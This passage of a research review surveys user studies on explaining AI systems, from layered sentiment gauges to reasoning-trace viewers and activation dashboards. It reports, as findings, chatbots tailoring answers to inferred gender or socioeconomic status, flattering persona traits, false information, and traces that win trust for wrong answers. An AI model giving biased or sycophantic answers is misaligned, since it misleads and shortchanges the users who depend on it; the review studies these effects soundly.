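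The colored words helped people understand the method. In the interviews, only half of the students who had started with the gauge alone understood how it worked, and one suspected it was responding to tone of voice. In Springer's other experiment, 53 people wrote two texts each, and the E-meter showed them the colored words three times per text. By the end, 52 of the 53 correctly explained that the system rates individual words and combines the ratings. Since everyone saw the colors, the experiment can't show how many would have worked this out without them, but it is good evidence that the colors were enough.

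In the same experiment, people spent by far the longest on the colored words the first time they saw them, and that was when most of them reported a better understanding. Later viewings often added little. People also looked about 7% longer for each point by which the E-meter's rating differed from their own. Springer recommends showing detail early on and whenever the system does something unexpected.

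### Hiding mistakes on the first layer

Springer and Whittaker suggest that users may benefit from "initially simplified feedback that hides potential system errors". But people who have to judge a system need to know about its errors, and a first layer that hides them could make a poor system look good.

The researchers give several reasons for the advice. People can fixate on small errors in a system that works well overall, and some of the things they take for errors, such as the weight on "I", are correct. Most people are also content with a rough idea of how a system works until something surprises them or the decision matters to them. Springer and Whittaker compare this to conversation, in which people normally explain themselves only when the situation calls for it. In the dissertation, Springer adds that an explanation nobody asked for can lower confidence by suggesting that something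 needs explaining. Under the proposal, anyone who wanted the detail could still get it by pressing the button.

Springer also limits the advice. Consumer apps may be able to hide their complexity, but doctors should not simply defer to a medical system, and its display may need to prompt them to question its predictions. Designers also need to expose and correct any false beliefs users hold about how a system works. The E-meter studies were low-stakes because nothing depended on the rating.

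These are fair reasons for keeping an everyday app uncluttered, but they don't show that AI reasoning should also be hidden until someone asks for it. Detail on request works best when people can tell that something is wrong, and E-meter users could tell because they knew their own moods. But if the archivist asks when a footbridge opened and gets a wrong answer of 1907, it looks as ordinary as the right one, so the archivist has no particular reason to open the next layer.

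*Interactive Explanation with Varying Level of Details* (Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues, 2023) draws on earlier research to distinguish sound explanations from complete ones. An explanation is sound if everything in it is true, and complete if it covers the whole system. A first layer can't be complete, but it can be sound, and it can also correct the mistakes people are likely to make about what it leaves out. A line under the E-meter's gauge reading "rates words one at a time and ignores context" would have corrected the most flattering false belief about the system without coloring any words. The sentence that Springer and Whittaker showed only after the first press of the button would largely correct that belief, so it would be better to show it from the start.

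### How much detail people want

Guesmi and colleagues studied RIMA, a system that infers researchers' interests from the keywords in their publications and recommends similar scientific papers. They designed basic, intermediate and advanced explanations of the recommendations and let users choose which to see, if any. Fourteen students and researchers thought aloud while trying the system and were then interviewed. Guesmi and colleagues conclude that this kind of control can suit people with different needs and can improve how transparent they find the system, their trust in it and their satisfaction.

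These findings are all interviewees' opinions. Fourteen interviews are a good way to learn what people want from each level, but not how common those wishes are, and the study was not designed to test whether the explanations helped anyone choose better papers.

Anik and Bunt (2026) tested layering more directly in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*. Their explanations described an AI system's training data, such as how developers had collected it and what they meant it for. The study had 32 participants and used four kinds of explanation. Each was either a summary or a detailed account, and either appeared all at once or revealed its parts on request. Varying these separately let the researchers distinguish the effect of having more detail from the effect of having to ask for it.

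The level of detail made a larger difference than revealing the parts on request. People who read the detailed explanations said they trusted the system more, found it fairer and understood it better. They preferred these explanations even though reading them took more mental effort. Revealing the parts on request made people feel that they had learned more, but it did not effectively reduce mental effort, which is the benefit designers usually expect.

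A companion workshop paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, reports that even the detailed explanations took only moderate effort, averaging 3.5 on a seven-point scale. Progressive disclosure may therefore have had little effort to reduce. Revealing parts on request also had no meaningful effect on trust or on how well people thought they understood.

Anik's own project page, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, gives a conflicting account. It reports that detailed explanations revealed in steps took about as little effort as the summaries and led to the best critiques, and that people preferred the summaries. The abstract and the workshop paper agree on effort and preference, so they are the better guide.

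The study was small, so its negative result does not rule out a useful reduction in effort from progressive disclosure. The project page describes random assignment to one of the four versions, which would mean comparing 16 people who saw everything at once with 16 who opened parts on request. A comparison of that size reliably detects only differences of about one standard deviation or more.

Anik and Bunt tried to measure understanding as well as opinion by asking participants to name a system's advantages and disadvantages, then scoring the accuracy of these critiques. The scoring was difficult because participants drew different, defensible conclusions from the same information, and Anik and Bunt consider the task a limited measure of understanding. The participants also had no real decisions to make.

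Anik and Bunt are wary of their own positive results, because an explanation can score well on trust and perceived understanding while leading people to overestimate what they know. Participants read some parts of the detailed explanations and skipped others, which may have let them pick out whatever supported their first impressions. Progressive disclosure could make that easier, since it requires readers to choose what to open. The summaries sometimes left people doubtful, which Anik and Bunt also treat as a risk, although doubt is a reasonable response to a summary that leaves out something important.

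The researchers suggest adding a short label that says what an explanation is not for. For example, a description of training data could carry a note that it does not show whether any individual prediction is correct. They also recommend giving the reader something to do next, such as inspecting part of the data or reporting a concern. The study did not test either idea.

### Exploring freely or following fixed settings

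Layered displays usually give the reader some control, and several researchers have tested whether interactive explanations work better than static ones. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, describe the earlier results as mixed. In one experiment, sliders improved people's understanding, but people took longer. In another, an interactive display increased satisfaction but not understanding. In a third, people with interactive explanations performed no better than the AI working alone, although they rated some of the AI models as more helpful. The interactive versions often contained more information than the static ones, which might explain any benefit.

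Kölmel and colleagues tried to keep the information equal. They gave 64 students an artificial classifier that took five numbers, labelled A to E, and output 0 or 1. Only A, B and C affected the output. The students had half an hour to work this out from counterfactual explanations, which show small changes that would reverse the output, such as raising A from 40 to 55. They could choose among ten examples and generate new sets of explanations as often as they liked.

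The settings made the explanations more likely to change some of the numbers than others, or excluded a number altogether. One group had fixed settings, another had settings that the computer changed at random, and the third controlled the settings with sliders. Afterwards, the students took a test that asked which numbers mattered, what the classifier would answer for new examples, and which changes would reverse an answer.

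| Average result | Fixed | Random | User-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of exploration (examples selected plus sets generated) | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Seconds spent per example | 65 | 114 | 52 |
| Score on the understanding test (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

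Students with the sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings but learned no more. They also found the task more demanding and more frustrating. They often used the sliders to exclude numbers altogether, which Kölmel and colleagues interpret as a way to simplify the task. All three groups were about equally satisfied with the explanations.

This is the strongest of these studies on understanding, because it tested what people had learned rather than relying on their own reports, but it is fairly small. Based on the averages and spread of the scores, a rough 95% range for the effect of the sliders, compared with fixed settings, is from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 1.2. A large benefit is therefore unlikely in this task, but a small one is possible. The task was also simple, with only five numbers and high scores in every group. Sliders might help more with a complicated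 system with more to discover.

Students with fixed settings rated their understanding more than a point higher than students with sliders, yet the two groups did about equally well on the test. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that the fixed display may have produced an illusion of explanatory depth. The sliders could also have made students underrate what they knew, since the difference in ratings does not show which group judged its understanding more accurately.

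The sliders changed how the explanations were generated rather than opening a layer of detail, so the result applies only partly to layered displays. It suggests that clicks and time spent exploring are poor measures of whether such a display works. Kölmel and colleagues recommend sensible default settings, with further controls revealed gradually and a short note on what each adjustment would help the user find out. They have not yet tested that version.

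## Experiments on reading and exploring reasoning traces

The colored words in the E-meter accurately showed how it reached its rating, but a reasoning trace may not accurately show how a model reached its answer. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether people can follow a trace, find errors in it, tell which parts influenced the model, and decide whether to accept the answer. A display that helps with one of these tasks may not help with the others.

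### A trace with chapters

ReTrace, the tool by Felder and colleagues, works on traces from DeepSeek-R1. A program splits the trace at every line break and numbers each line as a step. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then sorts the steps into four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking and refining it, and giving the final answer. Within each phase, it makes smaller groups with labels such as "Pausing to Rethink" or "Try Alternative". Only consecutive steps can share a group, so the trace keeps its order. Gemini also summarizes every phase and group, and the program puts the original steps underneath so that readers can check the summaries against them.

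Readers can see the result in two ways. One view fills the screen with blocks, one for each phase, and clicking a block expands it. The other is a timeline on which longer phases take up more room.

Both views depend on Gemini's judgment. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-R1 works out that a girl needs another $5 to buy a wallet, then checks this several times. In Gemini's summary, the model "rigorously verified its initial answer". The word "rigorously" evaluates the checking, which gives readers a reason to skip the steps below. Gemini also applied the label "Correction" to passages where the model redid its sums and got the same result, although the classification has a separate label for rechecking without progress. Someone reading only the labels would think the model had found and fixed mistakes.

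Felder and colleagues tested ReTrace on 18 people. Each person used the raw text and both views, with a different problem each time, and answered nine questions about each trace.

| Result | Raw text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median quality of people's summaries of the model's strategy (0–2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Median error in estimating how much of the trace was checking (percentage points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
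| People who found the step where the model became confident | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| People who judged the model's answer correctly | 17 | 17 | 16 |
| Median ease of the task (1–7) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Median workload (lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |

Seventeen of the 18 participants preferred one of the two views to the raw text. The task felt significantly easier with the timeline, and the workload was significantly lower with the blocks. Participants took about the same time with all three displays.

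The most dramatic result, on how much of the trace was checking, is the least informative, because ReTrace shows this figure on the screen. Checking made up 65.3% of the steps in one trace and 88.3% in another, so a participant who copied the number without its decimal would have been wrong by exactly 0.3 percentage points. The summaries are better evidence of understanding, because two researchers scored them without knowing which display each person had used. However, the gain was half a point on a three-level scale, and Felder and colleagues give no p-value for it.

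The study can't show whether ReTrace helps people catch wrong answers, because nearly everyone judged the answers correctly with every display. The problems were easy enough that participants could solve them without the trace. For example, one problem was to find how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May.

The tidier layout may also have made the reasoning look better. People gave the logic of the reasoning a median rating of 5 out of 5 with the blocks and 4 with the raw text, although the reasoning was the same. The difference is small and could be due to chance. But several participants used the views to criticise the model. One noticed that it had already solved all three problems by the end of the second phase, and others were surprised by how much time it spent rechecking.

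### Finding a planted mistake

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, directly tested how well people find errors. They had GPT-5 solve the same problems in six formats and kept the 27 that it got right in all six. They planted a single error, such as a wrong sum or a false assumption, in some of the solutions. Fifty people recruited through university classes looked for errors in a mix of correct and faulty solutions.

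| Format | People who liked it best | Planted errors located | False alarms on sound solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Ordered subproblems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| One of several sampled solutions, with a score for how many agreed | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

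Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer plans and subproblems but check reasoning better in plain steps. The evidence against plans is fairly strong, since people located little more than half of the errors in that format, even though it was the most popular. This is possibly because readers compare the execution with the plan and forget to compare either with the question. Subproblems hindered checking less. People located errors in them almost as often as in plain steps but raised more false alarms.

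Participants judged the formats more accurately than this conclusion suggests. Plans led plain steps in the popularity vote by only 13 people to 11. When Lim and colleagues asked which format made errors easiest to detect, more people chose plain steps than any other format. But subproblems came first for locating an error and for evaluating the reasoning critically, even though they produced the most false alarms.

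The percentages also rest on few judgments, at most 50 per format, because each person saw each format once in this task. Those judgments were split between sound and faulty solutions. The false-alarm rates would fit 5 out of 24 for subproblems and 2 out of 26 for plain steps, a difference of three answers. The gap in locating errors between plain steps and plans is much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

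People would probably find fewer errors in ordinary use, because participants in the experiment saw the same problem in all six formats, some with errors and some without, and could spot an error by comparing them. The order was random, so this should not have favoured any one format. But in the factual questions, Lim and colleagues planted errors only for the subproblem and template formats, which makes those two harder to compare with the rest.

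The findings don't contradict those on ReTrace, because Lim and colleagues compared texts written under different instructions, while ReTrace rearranges a single text. The solutions in their study also averaged fewer than four steps, so people could read every word. Plain text has an obvious advantage at that length, but a reader facing 15,000 tokens will skip most of them, so the labels matter.

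### Guessing what influenced the model

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people who read a reasoning trace correctly judge which steps led to which. They took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for easy maths problems and chose a target sentence in each. They then deleted one earlier sentence, left everything else in place, and had the model write the target sentence again with no randomness. If the new sentence meant something clearly different, the deleted sentence had influenced the target.

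Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question had four earlier sentences as options, only one of which had influenced the target sentence. As a hint, participants also saw how the target sentence would begin without that influence. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. A background in science or engineering made no difference, and neither did spending longer on a question. On half the questions, at least 50% of people chose the same answer, but that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

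One of the paper's examples shows why the task is so hard. In a problem about James, who runs 60-metre sprints, the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct option is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model would have started on something else. Another option also gives the length of each sprint, so it looks like the source. But deleting it makes no clear difference, presumably because the model can still find the figure in the original question.

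A reader who picks the sentence about sprint length has understood the argument and found where the fact appears, whereas Levy and colleagues were asking what made the model mention it at that moment. Their test also treats a sentence as having no influence if another sentence carries the same information. The low scores therefore show that people can't predict the effect of deleting a sentence, but they are weaker evidence that people misread the logic of a trace.

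People also scored much higher on traces from DeepSeek-R1 (38%) than on those from Qwen3-32B (21%, which is below chance). They may have been drawn to sentences that looked relevant but were redundant.

### Measuring influence by rerunning the model

Instead of leaving readers to guess, a display could mark the influential sentences. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, developed a way to find them that is similar to the rerun test by Du and colleagues, but with 100 runs instead of 50. From the runs without the sentence being tested, they keep only those where the model replaced it with something different in meaning. A run in which it wrote much the same thing again would reveal little about the effect of leaving the sentence out. They then compare how often each final answer came up:

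importance = sum over answers of P(answer without the sentence) × ln[P(answer without it) / P(answer with it)]

Suppose the model answers "19" in 30% of runs without a given sentence and in 90% of runs with it, and answers "20" in the rest. The sentence's importance is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.1), or about 1.03. If the sentence didn't change how often the model gave each answer, its importance would be 0.

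A small DeepSeek model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit normally takes four binary digits, so the model was at first heading for 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 becomes 110, which has only three digits. In sentence 13 the model decided to convert the whole number to decimal and then to binary, and its chance of reaching 19 rose sharply. An older method, which stops the model partway and has it answer immediately, misses this turning point because the model has not yet done the calculation.

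Across 20 traces, the most important sentences tended to be those where the model made a plan or reconsidered. Calculations mattered less, since they usually followed from a plan the model had already made. Bogdan and colleagues also measured importance in two other ways, based on how later parts of the trace draw on earlier sentences. Both measures correlated only weakly with the results of the reruns, at about 0.2.

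They released a web interface that draws a trace as a network. Important sentences appear as larger circles, dashed lines connect sentences that affect each other, and hovering over a circle shows alternative continuations. This would give readers the answers that participants in the experiment by Levy and colleagues could not guess. However, the interface is a proof of concept and all the paper's experiments are on models, so its value to readers is unknown. It also takes a lot of computation, about 14,400 reruns for a typical trace of 144 sentences.

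A large circle marks a turning point, which is not the same as a likely error. If the model makes the same arithmetic mistake in almost every rerun, the answers hardly change and the faulty sentence gets a small circle. A reader who looked only at the large circles could miss the kind of mistake that Lim and colleagues planted.

### Understanding the text and understanding the model

These experiments help explain how a display can improve comprehension and still leave people poor at judging the AI. Suppose the archivist opens a ReTrace view of the model's reasoning about the footbridge. The phases show that the model recalled 1907, considered 1911, checked twice and settled on 1907. The archivist could summarize this strategy accurately and would correctly answer all the questions that Felder and colleagues asked.

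The archivist still would not know whether the bridge opened in 1907. The model might have recalled something false at the start and made no faulty step after that, and no arrangement of the text would reveal the error. The archivist also would not know whether the model's checks had any effect. The model may have been committed to 1907 from its first token, as DeepSeek-R1 was to its answer about "New World Order" in the probe experiment by Boppana and colleagues. The archivist would need the council minutes to verify the date, and reruns or activations to find out whether the checks had any effect.

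Felder and colleagues say clearly that ReTrace is not evidence about the model's internal computation, but they sometimes imply more, for example when they write that the display gives people insight into the model's logic. They showed only that it helps people understand the text of the reasoning trace.

### Changing the reasoning

Some tools let users change the reasoning as well as inspect it. Pang and colleagues (2025) built Hippo, which lets users review and modify the topics in a model's reasoning. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026) aims to extend this idea to long conversations, where an early assumption may affect many later answers.

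In their example, a user asks for the "brother animal" of a fox, and the trace includes the possibility that the question is about a children's book. The user could confirm this, exclude the lines of thought that don't apply and ask for a new answer. The workspace would keep the original next to the new version. So far, the prototype only lets people view and navigate the reasoning, and Conklin and North are still evaluating it with users.

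Deleting a sentence of reasoning from the screen doesn't affect the model, so the program has to send the model the edited text and request a new continuation. Even then, the deleted idea may remain in an earlier answer, a summary, or encrypted reasoning that the company passes back to the model and the user can't read.

A changed answer after an edit does not prove that the edit caused the change, because the model might have answered differently on a second attempt anyway. Getting one new answer after an edit is like running the rerun test with a sample of one. This hardly matters to someone who just wants a better answer about foxes, but an auditor who wants to know why the model gave the first answer would need many reruns with and without the edit.

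### How often people accept wrong answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how well people judge whether an AI's answer is correct, the decision that matters most to an ordinary user. They gave high-school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly.

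Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw one addition, which was the full trace, a summary of it, an explanation of why the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against the answer. Another model wrote the explanation and the arguments afterwards.

Palod and colleagues emphasize "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This depends on how many right answers people accepted as well as on how many wrong ones, so it has to be converted. People who saw the trace accepted 64.5% of answers, and 41.9% of those were wrong, which makes 27% of all answers. Since half of all answers were wrong, people accepted 27/50, or 54%, of the wrong ones. The same calculation for the other groups matches the acceptance rates that the paper reports separately:

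| What people saw | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 54.2% | 60.4% | 6 |
| Reasoning trace | 54.0% | 75.0% | 21 |
| Summary of the trace | 51.0% | 66.0% | 15 |
| Explanation in favour | 58.0% | 74.0% | 16 |
| Arguments for and against | 46.9% | 67.7% | 21 |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, showing people the trace raised their acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces are "persuasive but not informative", making people accept more answers whether or not they are right. The results also contradict its claim that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People shown the trace judged about 60% of answers correctly, as many as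 people shown the arguments, and people shown the summary did better than those shown only the answer, on both right and wrong answers.

The paper's statistical tests don't settle the matter either. They compare each display with the arguments for and against, so none compares the trace with the bare answer. People accepted wrong answers more often with the trace than with the arguments, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.14). People did significantly worse on wrong answers with the explanation in favour than with the arguments (p = 0.017), and overall accuracy was significantly lower with the bare answer than with the arguments (p = 0.032). With 15 comparisons in the analysis, neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple testing.

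The groups were too small to rule out a harmful effect of the trace. Each figure for wrong answers comes from about 100 judgments, so the true effect could be anything from about 14 points fewer wrong answers accepted to 14 points more. Conklin and North cite a study by Nguyen and colleagues (2026) in which highlighting the supporting facts in a model's reasoning could help people recognise correct answers but also make incorrect ones more persuasive.

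### When an explanation feels helpful

There is better evidence of misleading persuasion elsewhere in the data from Palod and colleagues. After each judgment, they asked whether the reasoning had helped the participant understand how the model reached its answer. The percentages they report are precise enough to recover the underlying counts:

| Display | Did it help? | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
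|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Yes | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Reasoning trace | No | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |
| Arguments for and against | Yes | 53 of 73 (73%) | 30 of 66 (45%) |
| Arguments for and against | No | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

When people felt that a trace had helped them understand, they accepted almost every answer, right or wrong. They were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they felt the trace had not helped, perhaps because a confused trace warned them that the answer might be wrong. The pattern was reversed for arguments for and against an answer, where people who found the arguments helpful were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

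People answered the question after they had made their decision, so the feeling of understanding may not have led them to accept the answer. Those who had already decided that an answer was right may have been more inclined to call the reasoning helpful. Either way, a designer would learn little from these ratings alone about whether a trace had helped people catch mistakes.

Making a trace more pleasant to read could therefore remove a useful warning. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked 100 people to rate different kinds of reasoning. People found raw traces from DeepSeek-R1 the hardest to follow and the most frustrating. For being free of major gaps, they rated the raw traces 3.3 out of 5 and summaries of under 100 words 4.5, even though summaries that short have to leave out most of the steps. The study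 collected only ratings, so it doesn't show whether people who read the summaries would have missed more errors.

### Showing arguments for and against

Of the five displays, the arguments for and against led people to accept the fewest wrong answers. Palod and colleagues compare the idea to academic peer review, where a reviewer lists a paper's strengths and weaknesses and someone else decides. This display is also easy to build. It needs only the question, the answer and a second request to a model, so it would work with commercial models that withhold their traces.

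The arguments against an answer can be quite generic. For one calculus problem that DeepSeek-R1 had solved correctly, they listed possible slips, such as misapplying a symmetry rule or getting a sign wrong, with no evidence that the model had made any of them. But if such lists only made people suspicious, people should have accepted right answers less often too. They accepted them slightly more often than when they saw the answer alone, although the difference was not significant.

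The usefulness of the arguments also depends on how often the AI is right. In the experiment it was right half the time, and the arguments and the trace led to equally good decisions overall. Suppose instead that a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and that people accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. With the trace, they would accept 675 right answers and 54 wrong ones. With the arguments, they would accept about 609 right answers and 47 wrong ones, so they would avoid 7 mistakes but reject 66 more right answers. At those rates, the arguments are the better display only if accepting a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. These numbers are only a rough guide, because people would probably become more accepting as they learned that the model was reliable.

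## Experiments on showing internal states to ordinary chatbot users

A few research groups have shown people with no technical training readings of a chatbot's activations beside the conversation, rather than model-written text such as reasoning traces, summaries, or arguments for and against an answer. People like these displays, but it is less clear whether the displays help them judge the chatbot better, partly because the researchers had no independent record of how the chatbot behaved.

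### Gauges for a chatbot

Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) argued in *The System Model and the User Model* that chatbots need instruments, just as cars have fuel gauges and ovens have thermometers. The user model is what a chatbot represents about the person typing, and the system model is what it represents about itself, such as whether it is writing fiction or fact.

Portuguese speakers can sometimes see signs of the User Model, because addressing someone in Portuguese usually requires choosing a gender for them. In one conversation, ChatGPT used masculine forms until the user mentioned wearing a dress, then switched to feminine ones. An English speaker would not have seen the change.

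Viégas and Wattenberg expected such readings to be unstable and thought this was a reason to show them. For example, the cars drawn on a Tesla's screen sometimes jump between lanes at a stop light, which reminds the driver that the system makes mistakes. They also warned that some accurate readings would be unwelcome, such as a coding assistant's low estimate of its user's skill. The proposal was untested, and they had not yet found either model inside a large system. In a later version, *Dashboards for AI* (2025), they added that shared gauges could support legal limits, as speedometers support speed limits, but conceded that someone trying to make a chatbot say harmful things might use the gauges to succeed faster.

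### TalkTuner

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the User Model half of the proposal. Their system, TalkTuner, read the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the open-weight model LLaMa2Chat-13B.

The researchers had no real conversations labelled with these attributes, so they used language models to role-play users of each kind and trained probes on the resulting conversations. They ended each conversation with a line in the chatbot's voice, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and the probe read the activation at that line's last token. The best probes were right on 94% to 98% of the conversations held back for testing.

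The dashboard showed the top guess for each attribute with a confidence percentage, and users could click to see the alternatives. They could also "pin" an attribute, such as by setting gender to 100% male. The program then pushed the model's activations in the matching direction, and the chatbot answered again. For example, when asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights, but with the user's socioeconomic status set to low, it said there were no direct flights.

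Nineteen people used TalkTuner to plan a party outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education matched people's own descriptions 78% of the time. A dashboard that always displayed "adult, college-educated, female" would have scored at least 82%, because all 19 had degrees, at least 17 were aged 18 to 34, and 11 were women. Averaged over all turns, the readings were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

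A reading that is wrong about the user can still correctly show how the model has classified them, and so explain its advice. Chen and colleagues saw this several times, and it is the best argument for the display. One man, for example, kept getting suggestions for dresses while the dashboard showed his gender as female.

Nearly half the participants found biased answers, many of them by changing the settings. When one lowered the socioeconomic status, a Maldives itinerary went from 10 days to 8. Three got longer, more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. A single new answer could differ by chance, but a separate test supports the general finding. Given two answers to each of 30 questions per attribute, GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the kinds of user they were written for at least 93% of the time.

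Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether it represented them correctly. That is a poor guide to how much to rely on it, because a chatbot can represent someone's age correctly and still be wrong about flights. Five participants were uncomfortable seeing the readings, and seven worried about privacy.

Later work suggests that discomfort is not the usual reaction. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences from their own chat histories. The users were more curious than distressed, and objected mainly when an inference misrepresented them or the system might use it in ways they did not expect. A language model made these inferences by reading the chats, so the study did not test how people react to the idea of seeing a machine's internals.

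*Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2025) later tested similar controls with 14 people, who could adjust a chatbot's preferences, for instance with a slider from budget to luxury restaurants. The results suggest that adjusting the model's activations could match people's tastes better than prompting alone, although participants differed in how much control they wanted.

### Turning a personality into a score

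The ring-shaped chart in *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) belongs to the System Model half of the proposal. It is meant for people who create their own chatbots by writing a system prompt, the instructions a model reads before a conversation. A prompt that asks for a supportive companion may produce one that also flatters, and the creator normally discovers this only by chatting with it.

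To score a trait such as empathy, the program needs the direction in the activations that corresponds to it, called a persona vector. The researchers had Claude Haiku 3.5 write five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair asking for compassion and the other for detachment. It also wrote 40 situations, such as a close friend losing a job. The small model behind the chatbots, Llama-3.2-3B, answered every situation under every prompt, which gave 400 replies. GPT-4.1-mini rated the empathy in each reply, and the researchers discarded replies that did not fit their prompt. They then averaged the activations for each kind of reply and subtracted:

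persona vector b = average activation (compassionate replies) − average activation (detached replies)

To score a new system prompt, the program takes the activation a at the prompt's last token and measures how far it extends along b:

persona score = (a · b) / ‖b‖

Here a · b is the same weighted sum that scores any feature, and ‖b‖ is the length of b. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the compassionate replies averaged (4, 3) and the detached ones (1, −1). The persona vector is then (3, 4), which has length 5. A prompt with activation (2, 1) scores (6 + 4)/5 = 2. A prompt with activation (−1, −3) scores −3, which is on the detached side.

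Raw scores cover different ranges for different traits, so the researchers divided each score by the most extreme one they could get from prompts written to express that trait as strongly as possible. If the maximum for empathy were 8, a score of 2 would appear as 25% "empathetic" and 0% "unempathetic".

The chart has two rings around an avatar. The inner ring has a green sector for desirable traits, a red one for harmful traits and a grey one for neutral traits. The outer ring has a wedge for each of 16 traits (eight pairs of opposites). The higher a trait's score, the further its wedge sticks out, so an extreme personality has a spiky outline. Hovering over a wedge opens a pop-up with a short description, the percentage and the name of the opposite trait.

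### What 80 people did with the chart

Eighty people recruited online wrote a system prompt for a companion that would give emotional support. They predicted its traits and then chatted with it for up to ten minutes. Before chatting, 42 of them saw the chart and the rest saw only a list of traits with definitions. Everyone could go back and revise the prompt.

The predictions differed significantly from the persona scores on 11 of 15 traits. The researchers left out "toxic" because it never registered. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and funny than the scores indicated, and less serious, formal and sycophantic.

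The chart did not change what people built. Those who saw it wrote 1.64 different prompts on average, against 1.58 for the others, and the finished chatbots had similar scores. The chart also made no significant difference to how well people thought they could predict unintended behavior. Yet those who saw it rated its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again 6.05.

Trust after the chat was higher with the chart, averaging 5.60 out of 7 against 5.13 without it (p = 0.042). The gap was a little under half of the typical spread between people (Cohen's d = 0.46). This is weak evidence for Karny and colleagues' conclusion that the chart increased trust, because the chart group was already slightly more trusting before seeing it, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). Greater trust would be desirable only if the chatbots deserved it,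 which the study did not test.

The researchers suggest that the task was too easy for the chart to matter, since most sensible prompts produce an acceptable support chatbot, and that people may need more than one session to learn to use the chart. They also propose reminding people to think critically about it. However, people made their predictions before the chart appeared, so the study measured how well they predict the scores unaided and did not test whether the chart helps.

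### What the persona score can and can't establish

"Misjudged" in this study means that someone disagreed with the persona score. Nobody checked the predictions or the scores against what the chatbots later said.

People's predictions correlated positively with the scores on all 15 traits, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. But people misjudged the level of the scores, which depends on a scale they had never seen. A full score for empathy matches the most extreme prompt the researchers had generated, and shorter prompts tended to get larger scores for the same content. Someone who predicted 8 out of 10 for a plainly kind chatbot may have been right about the chatbot and wrong only about the scale. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that converting people's ratings to the scale of the scores may also have made the predictions look too extreme.

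The researchers tested whether the scores followed the instructions in a prompt. For each trait, Haiku wrote 25 prompts at five intended levels, and the researchers calculated R², the share of the variation in the scores that the intended level explained. R² was between 0.73 and 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, 0.56 to 0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement, and only 0.34 for hallucination, the tendency to make things up.

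The chart did not show these differences in reliability. The wedge for "hallucinatory" had the same range and the same kind of pop-up as the wedge for "empathetic", though it was much less reliable. Putting every trait on one scale makes the chart easier to read, but it also makes the readings look equally reliable. Four of the 11 misjudged traits (encouraging, factual, honest and sycophantic) come from the three persona vectors with the poorest fit, so some of those apparent misjudgments may be errors in the score.

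Even an R² of 0.90 shows only that the score varies with the prompt's instructions, which the model may not follow. One participant's experience does support the chart. This person had explicitly asked for truth and honesty, saw on the chart that these were not a priority, and then got false information from the chatbot.

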